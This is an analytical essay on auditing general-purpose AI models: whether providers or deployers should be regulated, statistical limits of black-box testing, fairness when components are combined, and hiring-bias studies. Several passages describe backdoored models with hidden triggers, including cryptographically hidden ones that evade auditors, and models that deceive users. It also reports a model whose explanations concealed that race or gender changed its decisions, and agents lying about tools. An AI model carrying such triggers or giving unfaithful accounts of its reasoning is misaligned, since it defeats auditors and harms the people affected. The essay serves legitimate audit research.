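Technical rules can also be easy to avoid. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be as risky or riskier. Rules that select AI models by the computing power used to train them have a similar weakness. A Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), OpenAI's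 o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, although it could beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. An auditor can examine a small model as easily as a large one, but a law requiring audits must specify which models it covers.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of several technology companies, objects to relying on pre-release tests because, to foresee the harm a system might do, testers would have to anticipate every dangerous task, tool and setting, including tools not yet invented. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) compares AI with people, who are all capable of crime but whom the law punishes only for what they do. He wants independent assessors to continuously monitor how systems behave in practice.

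The comparison supports less than the title suggests. Stoica's examples include drivers and doctors, who have to pass tests before they start. He accepts this and would keep testing before release as a baseline.

Wang and colleagues would also make exceptions for rules aimed at the technology itself if rules about use are impractical, if the harm is severe, plausible and due to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Candidates include help with making biological weapons, because punishing someone after an attack would be too late, and image generators that produce sexual pictures of real people. They also don't think providers should escape responsibility for downstream harm.

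### Faults that a deployer cannot find or repair

The main reply is that some faults begin in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model that learned in training to deceive its users. Those users generally cannot detect this tendency or do much about it, and they may be its victims. Ball and Ramakrishnan noted in 2025 that researchers disagreed about whether experiments on deception were a good guide to behaviour outside the laboratory, but the argument does not depend on deception.

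They also mention attacks in which someone plants text in a model's training data so that the model malfunctions when it meets a particular trigger. Suppose this has happened to the model the clinic uses. The clinic's auditor could ask thousands of ordinary questions without using the trigger, and would find nothing wrong. If a patient happened to use it, the clinic could block that phrase or change to another model, but it could not inspect the training data or find out whether there were other triggers. The employer and the software company might be using the same faulty model. An audit of the provider has at least some chance of finding the fault at its source.

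Benjamin Laufer, who studies AI regulation, gives a similar example in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* A firm that makes software to summarise doctors' notes can test it on clinical cases and have people review the results. But the firm cannot easily identify weaknesses that came with the model, and the model's provider cannot anticipate every clinical use.

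Putting every duty on deployers can also be expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill that would have required risk assessments from organisations using AI in important decisions. The bill defined those decisions so broadly that a business might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the ad. It would also have required users to answer technical questions that even AI researchers might struggle with.

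Rules for deployers create a further problem if they change what providers do. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) use a mathematical model in which a provider invests in safety first, and a specialist company then adapts the product and adds to its safety. They prove that, under a broad range of assumptions about costs, a weak minimum standard for the specialist alone can make the finished product less safe than having no standard.

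To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each point of safety in the finished product earns each of two companies 2 million dollars, and adding x points costs a company x²/5 million. Without regulation, each adds 5 points, because a sixth would cost it 2.2 million and earn it only 2 million. The product reaches 10 points, and each company earns 20 million, spends 5 million and keeps 15 million.

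Now the law requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 8 safety points. If the provider adds nothing, the specialist has to add all 8. That costs the specialist 12.8 million and earns it 16 million, so it is still worth doing. The provider also earns 16 million but spends nothing, which is better than the 15 million it made before. It therefore stops investing, and the product's safety falls from 10 points to 8. Without the law, the provider would have earned only 10 million by adding nothing, because the specialist would have added only 5 points.

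Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the law requires 6 points from the provider and 12 in the finished product, each company adds 6 points and keeps 16.8 million. The product is safer and both companies are better off, because each knows that the other has to contribute.

This is a reason to worry about rules that cover only deployers, but Laufer and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, so they are not evidence that any existing law has backfired. The effect appears only when the standard is no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway, and the range of standards that cause it can be narrow. Their model concerns required investment, so it applies to audits only where an audit enforces a minimum. It also treats safety as a single quantity that the specialist can always increase. If the clinic cannot repair a fault from training at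 any price, its own spending substitutes less well for the provider's than the model assumes.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would direct regulation mainly at the large companies that develop the most capable systems, for example those that spend over a billion dollars a year on AI research and development. This would cover risks that aren't tied to a particular model or use, such as poor protection of research secrets. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar approach for audits, but Ball and Ramakrishnan co-authored that work, so the agreement is not independent.

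The party responsible for a harm may not have the evidence of what caused it. A court can hold an employer responsible for a discriminatory CV screener even if the best evidence about the cause is in the model provider's training records. Somebody has to be able to examine those records, and an audit of the application alone will not include them.

The remaining disagreement is about how useful a model audit is to deployers. If the results apply to applications built on the model, one audit could save thousands of deployers from repeating the same work. Otherwise, model audits are mainly useful for faults that deployers cannot find or repair, and the employer and the clinic will each have to test their own systems almost from scratch.

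## Mathematical limits on what testing can show

If the auditor asks the provider's model ten thousand questions and finds nothing wrong, what deployers can conclude depends partly on arithmetic, which supports weaker conclusions about a general-purpose model than about software with one job.

### Rare in testing, common in use

Imagine that the clinic's assistant gives dangerous advice whenever a patient mixes two languages in one message. Such messages make up 1 in 100,000 of the auditor's prompts but 5% of what the clinic's patients write. Each prompt has a 99.999% chance of missing the fault, so the chance that all 10,000 miss it is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. Raising the auditor's chance of finding the fault from about 10% to 95% would take about 300,000 prompts (ln(20) / 0.00001). If the auditor sampled messages from the clinic's own patients instead, about 60 would be enough.

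Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this reasoning into a limit on any estimate of risk. The proof compares a safe model with a faulty one that gives identical answers except to certain inputs, called triggers. An auditor who sees only the outputs tries to estimate the average harm the model will do in use. Whatever method the auditor chooses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

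(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

- m is the number of tests, here 10,000.
- ε (epsilon) is the share of test inputs that are triggers, here 0.00001.
- δ (delta) is the share of real inputs that are triggers, here 0.05.
- L is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If dangerous advice counts as 1 and sound advice as 0, L is 1.

The term (1 − ε)^m is the chance that the auditor meets no trigger, about 0.905. The whole expression comes to 0.011, a minimum error of 1.1 percentage points when the true rate of dangerous advice is either zero or 5%. In practice the error will usually be larger, because an auditor who has met no trigger must give the same estimate for both models, and even the best compromise, 2.5%, is wrong by 2.5 points either way. The formula gives a lower figure because the proof counts only part of the error. With 300,000 tests, the formula's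 minimum falls to 0.06 points.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The auditor draws inputs at random from a fixed collection and cannot sample real use. The faulty model also shows no sign of its fault outside the triggers, whereas a real one might answer slightly oddly when a message contains a single foreign word. Srivastava's examples are a chatbot whose testers rarely used toxic language and a self-driving car rarely tested in snow. Anyone who thought of those dangers could test for them deliberately, so the formula applies to an auditor who does not know where to look.

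Srivastava also considers an adaptive auditor, who chooses each question based on earlier answers. The proof for this case scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so no way of choosing questions has more than an mε chance of finding one. The minimum error is then (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about two in a million in the clinic example. It is so small because randomly scattered triggers are as rare in real use as in testing.

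Srivastava needs cryptography to make triggers common in use yet hidden from an auditor who asks clever questions. Whoever controls the deployment uses a secret key to produce triggers, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an auditor without the key cannot find them in any practical amount of time. This is a reason to worry about sabotage, but ordinary patients, who also lack the key, would not be able to produce the triggers either.

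An auditor with white-box access can use a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity and signals when the fault is active. Under Srivastava's formula, an auditor whose probe is right 90% of the time can estimate the risk to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, from about 1.5 million samples of real use and as many test inputs. But an auditor who can sample real use could get the same guarantee without a probe by judging about 18,000 of the model's answers and taking the average.

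The proof's correction for the probe's errors is also wrong. If triggers make up 5% of inputs and always cause harm, the corrected estimate of the harm they cause is about 0.36, when it should be 1. The case for white-box access therefore needs other support.

### What it costs to test many uses

Knowing what to test for does not settle how many cases to test. Suppose that a CV screener built on the model selects 30% of men and 24% of women, an impact ratio of 0.80. The usual formula for the number of applicants an auditor needs in each group is

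n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 855

The 1.96 sets the significance level, the chance of finding a gap when none exists, at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power of the test, the chance of detecting a real gap of this size, at 80%. Six groups require 5,130 cases, and the same assurance for 50 different uses of the model requires 256,500.

Large gaps take far fewer test cases to find. Distinguishing a rate of 30% from one of 15% takes about 118 cases per group. But comparing each of five groups with a sixth in 50 uses makes 250 comparisons, and about 12 of them would look significant by chance even if the model treated all the groups alike. The simplest correction raises the total to about 680,000 cases.

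Whether these numbers are prohibitive depends on who judges the outputs. A program can generate hundreds of thousands of CVs and count the yes-or-no decisions. A doctor who spent five minutes on each of 256,500 replies to patients would need about 21,000 hours.

Auditors can reduce the number of cases by reusing the same CV with different names, as in the audit studies of employers. Suppose that swapping a man's name for a woman's changes the decision on 10% of CVs, favoring the man in 8% and the woman in 2%. The gap is still six points, but auditors now need only about 216 CVs to detect it. Testing 50 uses with six versions of each CV requires 64,800 cases. But such a test measures only the effect of the name, and real applicants differ in other ways too.

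Auditors can also use fewer queries by testing in stages and stopping early when the answer is clear. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes one such method, which controls false alarms across many comparisons. The method used about a third fewer queries than exhaustive testing on hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. It also found biases that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as one related to the formality of an applicant's writing.

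Pooling all 50 uses would reduce the number of cases the most, to 5,130 in total, but it works only if the gap is the same in every use. Otherwise, gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, the screener might select 30% of men for every job, but 36% of women for warehouse work and 24% for accountancy. If equal numbers of women apply for each job, the pooled rate is 30% for both sexes, and the auditor reports no gap although there is one in each job.

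Pooling is reasonable when the uses share a configuration, the same kinds of people supply the inputs, and a good result means the same thing in each. The auditor should still check whether the gap varies between uses by more than chance would explain. If it varies a little, the auditor can use partial pooling, which adjusts each use's estimate towards the average, most strongly where there are few cases. This helps with a use that resembles the others, which an untested use of a new kind may not.

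### Fair parts, unfair wholes

Another difficulty arises when an application decides in several steps. Suppose the retailer puts 1,000 men and 1,000 women through two stages. A language model first reads their CVs, and another tool then scores recorded interviews.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Pass the CV stage | 600 (60%) | 510 (51%) | 0.85 |
| Pass the interview stage | 300 (50% of 600) | 217 (42.5% of 510) | 0.85 |
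| Pass both | 30% | 21.7% | 0.72 |

Each stage is above the four-fifths threshold, but the whole process is below it. A third stage with the same ratio would lower the overall ratio to 0.61.

Multiplying the two ratios gives the combined ratio only if the second auditor tests the interview tool on people who passed the CV stage. If each auditor tests a tool on all the applicants, the two results do not determine the combined ratio. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and each tool, tested alone, passes half of each group, a ratio of 1.00. If both tools pass the same men but choose independently among the women, 500 men and 250 women pass both, and the combined ratio is 0.50.

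Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved more general results of this kind, mainly for individual fairness, which holds that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should have similar chances. They showed that components that are fair in isolation can form an unfair system, and that seemingly unfair components can form a fair one. Testing only the components therefore cannot reliably show whether the whole system is fair.

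In one example from online advertising, an employer advertises a job and treats equally qualified men and women alike, but a household-goods company outbids it for new mothers. The employer notices that too few women see the job and bids more for women in general. It then reaches more women who are not mothers, so its figures for men and women balance, but mothers still do not see the advertisement. An audit by sex would find nothing wrong, and the employer may have no lawful way to collect data on who is a parent.

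Some apparent failures matter less. In another example, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of success, while half of group A has a 50% chance and the other half is certain to succeed, so both groups average 75%. If everyone applies twice, 93.75% of group B but only 87.5% of group A succeed at least once. This creates a gap between the groups, even though individuals' chances of success have moved closer together.

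Dwork and Ilvento also offer remedies. In the advertising case, the platform can pick an advertiser at random and apply only that advertiser's fair rule. This preserves fairness for both advertisers, but the platform shows fewer advertisements.

Applications built on language models contain many such combinations. Neumann and Singh, who gave the example of the mental health chatbot, describe how effects build up along a supply chain. One component can amplify, weaken or cancel the effect of another. An agent may also choose its tools only after the user has made a request. If it is free to use or ignore each of ten tools, there are 1,024 possible sets, not counting the order of use. Neumann and Singh suggest tracing data and changes through each point where components interact.

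*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides some experimental evidence of such effects. The researchers tested three chains of AI agents on two datasets, using prompts to introduce bias. The bias spread from agent to agent and shifted the final decisions in ways that the agents' separate behaviour did not explain. Adding a machine-learning component to arbitrate helped, within limits. The experiments covered only gender and used a single prompt template for each direction of bias.

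An auditor or developer does not necessarily have to correct every part of a system, even though the parts combine unpredictably. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concerns systems that, like the clinic's assistant, search a collection of documents before answering. Every reduction in unfairness it reports came from changing the reranker, the component that orders the retrieved documents before the model reads them. The researchers could tell that this worked because they measured the final output. The mathematical results likewise imply that auditors should measure the final output and use tests of the parts to find causes.

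### Is a fair general-purpose model impossible?

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that the standard definitions of fairness either do not extend to general-purpose language models or cannot be met in practice.

Some definitions of fairness require a system to ignore sensitive information. A lender can delete the column marked "gender" from a table of loan applications, but ordinary text has no such column. If a story explains that a woman found travel in South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, deleting her origin removes the explanation. Language models can also infer a writer's age, location and gender from other clues.

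Other definitions of fairness compare groups, for example by requiring equal selection rates. Those rates depend on who applies, and a model trained on a vast body of text has no particular population of applicants. Fairness requirements also conflict between uses. A lender should usually disregard gender, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant, so removing that information from the model to make lending fairer would harm the doctor's patients. Combining fair components also doesn't guarantee a fair system, for the reasons Dwork and Ilvento gave.

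Despite its title, the paper by Anthis and colleagues is not a mathematical proof. They state that their claims "were not developed mathematically" and leave open how far a model could be partly fair. Their point about populations relies on a theorem from *Impossibility results for fair representations* by Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021). According to the theorem, any rule that does not give everyone the same answer will select the two groups at very different rates in some population.

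The proof is short. Take a screener that accepts at least one man and rejects at least one woman, and imagine a pool that contains only men it accepts and women it rejects. It selects 100% of the men and none of the women. (If it accepts every woman and rejects some men, reverse the roles.)

The theorem also applies to the retailer's old single-purpose software, which people do audit, so it cannot be what distinguishes general-purpose models. Lechner and colleagues accept that a designer who knows the population can achieve equal selection rates. The two cases differ in degree, because the provider of a general-purpose model knows much less than the retailer about the people the software will assess.

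Lechner and colleagues also prove a limit on transforming data once so that any decision rule built on it has equal error rates across groups. When two different tasks draw on the same population, no transformation can guarantee this and still permit perfect accuracy on both tasks, unless qualified people are equally common in both groups. The guarantee has to hold for every possible rule, including one that a malicious user designs to discriminate. An auditor of the employer's screener has an easier job, because there is only one rule to examine.

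Weaker guarantees are possible. *Fair Representation* (2021) proves that suitably transformed data can approximately satisfy seven definitions of group fairness, even for users who try to discriminate. The proof covers all prediction tasks that meet a condition on the transformed data, so it does not contradict the impossibility results.

The argument about conflicting demands is strong against removing gender from the model itself but weaker against removing it from a finished application. The employer can strip names from CVs or instruct the model to disregard gender without affecting the clinic. Anthis and colleagues themselves suggest that following such instructions may eventually make models fairer in particular settings, though they warn that a model could also reinforce its own blind spots.

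As in other audits, an auditor can therefore assess whether a particular application is fair for a known group of people, but not whether the model is fair for every use. Anthis and colleagues recommend testing particular applications, and they want providers to share information about how people use their models so that outsiders can design these tests.

### How close real models come to the worst case

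Srivastava proves that a hidden fault could escape ten thousand tests, using a deliberately constructed worst case. The proof does not show that any actual model has such a fault. Srivastava states that the bounds do not imply that typical models behave this way; only measurements can show how often they do.

Real models have rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Pooling results from uses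 in which people phrase things differently can therefore be misleading.

Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure such failures with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated questioning. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled its answers, and corrected mathematically for the alteration. The method helps with rare answers to a known question, but the auditor still has to think of the question.

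In some respects, real failures are more predictable than the worst case. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each query was to produce a bad answer and found that the highest probabilities rose in a regular pattern as they added queries. From 900 queries they forecast the risk over 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Srivastava's worst case would have no such pattern to extrapolate, because the faulty model behaves exactly like a safe one until a trigger appears. However, Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source, and that assumption is in doubt.

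A provider can avoid much of that doubt by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers took conversations that users had held with one ChatGPT model, had its successor write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For one fault, in which the model used web search as a calculator, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the true figure was 35.2. Overall, the method did no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, although it did better where rates had changed substantially.

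Most of the largest errors came from the simulation's failure to reproduce the real system accurately, especially its tools. Without that problem, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, which roughly measures how much changes in users' conversations from one model to the next affected the results. In the clinic example, by comparison, the trigger is 5,000 times as common in use as in testing.

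Outside auditors generally cannot obtain these conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, therefore repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions for three recent models were within about a factor of three on average, which is surprisingly good for such old data. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest.

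These results suggest that ordinary chat is usually some way from the worst case and that agents may be closer to it. But they come from a provider's study of its own models and count only the faults its researchers had defined. Williams and colleagues also excluded business accounts and software that connects to the models through OpenAI's programming interface, which is how a clinic or an employer would typically use them. The forecasts therefore cover changes from one version of ChatGPT to the next, but not the difference between ChatGPT's users and a clinic's patients.

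## Experiments on whether test results carry over to other uses

A deployer needs to know whether an auditor's results on one task carry over to the task it plans to use the model for. Researchers can check this by measuring the same property of the same models in two settings and comparing the results. Most of these experiments measure gender or racial bias. Others test whether a model that refuses harmful requests still does so after fine-tuning.

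### Standard bias tests and realistic writing

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) tested three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 and four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM for links between gender and occupation. It used 40 occupations, 20 held mostly by men and 20 mostly by women.

The experiments began with tests from the existing literature. One uses 3,160 short sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and the model must identify whom "he" refers to. A biased model assigns the right answer a higher probability when the sentence fits a stereotype. Another test gives the model a fragment, such as "accountant is", and compares the probability that the next word is male ("he", "his", "boy") with the probability that it is female. Few people would continue the fragment with either kind of word, so this test compares two unlikely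 outcomes.

The researchers then had the models write texts that a customer might want: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant, a profile of an imaginary accountant who uses some product, and a simple paragraph about an accountant for someone learning English. They collected at least 30 texts for each task and occupation, and used pronouns to classify each text as about a man or a woman.

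Three measures summarise the results:

- Neutrality is the average gap between the male and female shares, whichever is larger.
- Skew is the average of the male share minus the female share, so it is positive if the model favours men overall.
- Stereotype is the share of texts that match the occupation's majority gender minus the share that do not, again averaged over occupations.

These measures can disagree about which of two models is more biased. A model that writes 90% of engineers as men and 90% of nurses as women scores 0.8 on both neutrality and stereotype but 0 on skew. A model that writes only about women scores 1 on neutrality, −1 on skew and 0 on stereotype.

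Of the three Llama-2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three standard tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three tasks, each with three measures). Choosing a model at random would have done slightly better, finding the least biased one in three of nine comparisons on average. The Flan-PaLM models showed a similar pattern. Results also barely agreed across the realistic tasks, so a good result on bedtime stories was a poor predictor of a good result on profiles.

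With only nine comparisons, standard tests that identify the best model half the time would still have about a 9% chance of being right in two or fewer. The real uncertainty is larger because all nine comparisons involve the same three models. Lum and colleagues also wrote the realistic prompts themselves, since data on how people use these models were scarce. Their experiment is a good reason not to choose a model for a particular use by its score on a standard test, but it does not prove that these scores are unrelated to performance in that use.

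### A hiring prompt with more detail

An auditor of the employer's CV screener would test it on CVs, not bedtime stories. Even that test can mislead if it leaves out too much of the setting in which the employer uses the screener.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) starts with a simple matched-CV test. Karvonen and Marks gave models real CVs from IT workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked whether to interview the person. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In this test, the interview rates of Black and white applicants differed by less than two percentage points in all four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Earlier studies had also found that such instructions work.

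Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. They didn't change the CVs or the instructions against discrimination. With details from Meta, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all the settings, the average gaps reached 12 points. An employer that interviewed 51% of one group and 40% of another, an 11-point gap, would have an impact ratio of 0.78, just below the four-fifths line.

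The effect depended on how the details were combined. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone at that last step, so Karvonen and Marks replaced it with an older version. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The gaps were about as large after the researchers removed the mentions of diversity from Meta's description, so those phrases don't seem to explain them.

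The models' explanations also did not reveal that race or gender affected their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but mentioned neither in its explanations.

An auditor of the general-purpose model would have trouble covering every way an employer might prompt it. Four instructions, two answer formats, four company settings (none, Meta, General Motors and Palantir) and two levels of selectivity already make 64 possible prompts. The employer uses only one of them, and an auditor who knows which one can test it. Real hiring is more complex than even these prompts, which typically had no detailed job description, and the study compared only two races and two genders.

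Karvonen and Marks also reduced the gaps by identifying the patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to race and gender, and neutralising them while the model was running. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting they tried, but it requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model does not have.

### Summaries and rankings

Software that only summarises each CV for a recruiter gives an auditor no selections to count.

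In *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), Seshadri, Chen and colleagues studied a process in which one model ranks CVs against a job advertisement and another summarises the best ones. They used 525 synthetic CVs and 1,175 from a public collection, and added names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. They scored the summaries for reading ease, reading time, positive tone, subjectivity, and how favourably they portrayed the candidate. Human resources workers compared pairs of summaries, and their preferences supported using these measures.

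For each measure and type of summary, the researchers then tested whether the average score changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. Across six models, at most 3% of the tests showed a statistically significant difference for gender, but up to 20% did for race.

Seshadri and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, roughly 20% of the candidates who reach this stage could be described less favourably. Their figure is a percentage of statistical tests, not candidates, so it does not support that claim. A small average change over hundreds of CVs can be statistically significant without altering a recruiter's opinion of anyone. The auditor still has to decide how large a difference in tone would be unfair, and there is no equivalent of the four-fifths rule for summaries.

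The ranking stage is easier to measure, but its results are easy to misread. When the researchers changed the name on a CV ranked in the top five, the CV fell out of the top five 46% of the time on average. Replacing a name with another from the same demographic group had nearly as much effect, so the 46% figure alone does not show severe discrimination. One ranking model, mistral-embed, dropped 73% of its top five when the researchers only replaced line breaks with spaces.

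Much of the problem is therefore unstable rankings, although there was some bias too. With mistral-embed, changing a man's name to a woman's removed a CV from the top five 63% of the time, while the opposite change did so only 28% of the time. Mistral-embed most often put white men at the top, while a model from Cohere favoured white women. A matched-CV audit of a ranking system should include a control in which the name changes but the group does not. Without it, an auditor could mistake instability for discrimination and recommend the wrong fix.

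### One CV, six ways of asking

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026) tested four recent open-weight models on 14 jobs in India. Each job had one CV that just met the requirements and 14 variants that either lacked some required qualifications or had some extra desirable ones, for a total of 210 CVs. Fifteen experts in the relevant fields reviewed the material, with an average agreement of 81%.

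The models judged the CVs in six formats: a yes-or-no decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two CVs, and a ranking of four. An auditor's conclusions would depend heavily on the format. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic CV an average score of 72.0 out of 100. The average fell to 59.5 when the CV lacked three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when it had three extra ones. When asked for a yes-or-no decision, the same model shortlisted every version every time. An auditor who saw only those decisions might conclude that the model ignored the requirements.

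The same score can also mean different things in different models. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73. A score of 60 is therefore above the cut-off for MiniMax-M3 but well below it for GPT-OSS-120B. An employer who switched from one to the other and kept the same cut-off would apply a different hiring standard, possibly without realising it.

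When comparing two CVs, all four models were more likely to choose the stronger one if it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first, and 58% more often when it came second. An auditor who always put the stronger candidate second would overestimate how good the system was.

The results on names were more reassuring. Roy and colleagues made 80 versions of each CV, half of them with surnames common among India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the constitution protects. The surnames had no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting, and a parallel test with American surnames showed little or no bias. Some individual gaps were large. For example, GPT-OSS-120B scored one weakened CV at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. But the gaps went in both directions, and with 80 names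 per CV, some large gaps are likely by chance.

This does not contradict Karvonen and Marks, because Roy and colleagues did not test whether describing the company's culture would bring out a bias. They treat readiness for use as depending on the whole configuration, including the prompt and the screening rules, and recommend a small pilot study for each type of job.

### Matched applications for one job

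Conventional methods work much better once the use is fixed. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that had both a CV and a recorded interview. For each application, they gave a model the job requirements, the CV and the interview transcript, and asked it for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

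The researchers first calculated impact ratios for GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants if only a rating of 5 counted as a pass, but worse if a 4 was enough. These estimates were imprecise, and they could not show whether the model was biased or the groups had different qualifications.

Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing only names, pronouns and other obvious clues to race and gender. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated them. Women generally received moderately higher ratings than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants received higher ratings than white applicants, although the racial gaps were smaller for Mistral's models. Differences in qualifications cannot explain these gaps, because all versions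 of an application described the same experience.

Using GPT-3.5, the researchers also reworded the prompt in four ways, left out the interviews, told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination, and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The pattern held, and the sizes of the gaps changed only modestly.

Different starting points may explain why Karvonen and Marks found fragile results while Gaebler and colleagues found more stable ones. Karvonen and Marks started with short prompts, in which instructions against bias had almost closed the gap, and adding detail reopened it. Gaebler and colleagues started with complete applications, where the gap was already present, and an instruction about discrimination did not remove it. Perhaps realistic material brings out a model's bias, and further changes within the same job then matter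 less. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies also used different models.

Gaebler and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply elsewhere, and cite other studies that found disparities in the opposite direction. They also point out that software could pass a matched-name audit and still treat groups differently. When they deleted names, pronouns and similar clues from the real applications, the impact ratios changed little, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained.

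### Bias that persists through prompting

Other experiments suggest that deployers can learn something useful from a test of the underlying model. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) measured bias before and after models were adapted by prompting. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a longer follow-up by the same team at Apple, did the same.

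Mackraz and colleagues used the same pronoun sentences as Lum and colleagues. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They did this first by comparing the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, then by asking a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples. If a model linked engineers to men in the first test, it nearly always did so in the second. The correlation between the two tests across occupations was at least 0.94 for all four models, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. It remained at least 0.92 when the researchers added instructions to promote equality or to be misogynistic.

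Sivakumar and colleagues measured other kinds of bias with a set of questions about stereotypes, and these results varied more. The lowest correlation for any model was 0.98 for age but 0.42 for nationality.

A high correlation means that the same occupations remain the most affected, but the overall amount of bias can still change. If every gap halved, the correlation would be exactly 1. The team's own figures show why this matters to someone choosing a model. They average the gaps over all the occupations, ignoring direction:

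| Model | Average gap before prompting | Average gap with three worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0% | 11.2% |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 25.7% |

Llama 3 8B was the most biased of the four models before prompting and the second least biased afterwards, although its pattern across occupations hardly changed. Both tests used the same sentences, so the experiments show that bias can persist when someone asks a question differently, which is a much smaller change than going from pronouns to bedtime stories or CVs.

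### Why the findings differ

The findings disagree partly because the researchers compared different things. Lum and colleagues compared models with each other and found that the least biased model changed with the task. The Apple team looked at which occupations a given model was biased about and found that these stayed much the same across tasks. Both findings could be true if, for example, every model associates nurses with women in every task, but the strength of the association varies enough to change the order of the models.

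The choice of measure also affects whether results carry over. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared bias test results for 19 older models with the models' bias in tasks such as detecting hate speech and continuing a piece of text. Most of the correlations were weak and some were negative, partly because the tests and tasks measured different things. A test that looked for associations with unpleasant words had a correlation of only 0.21 with gender differences in how toxic the models' writing was. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the test used toxic words instead. For race, the same change left the correlation at 0.41, so matching the test more closely to the task does not always help.

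The kind of adaptation probably matters as well. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) studied BERT, a small language model that companies often fine-tuned to sort text into categories. They trained it to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia. Disturbing BERT's weights before fine-tuning had little effect on the bias of the finished classifiers. The fine-tuning data explained more of that bias than BERT did.

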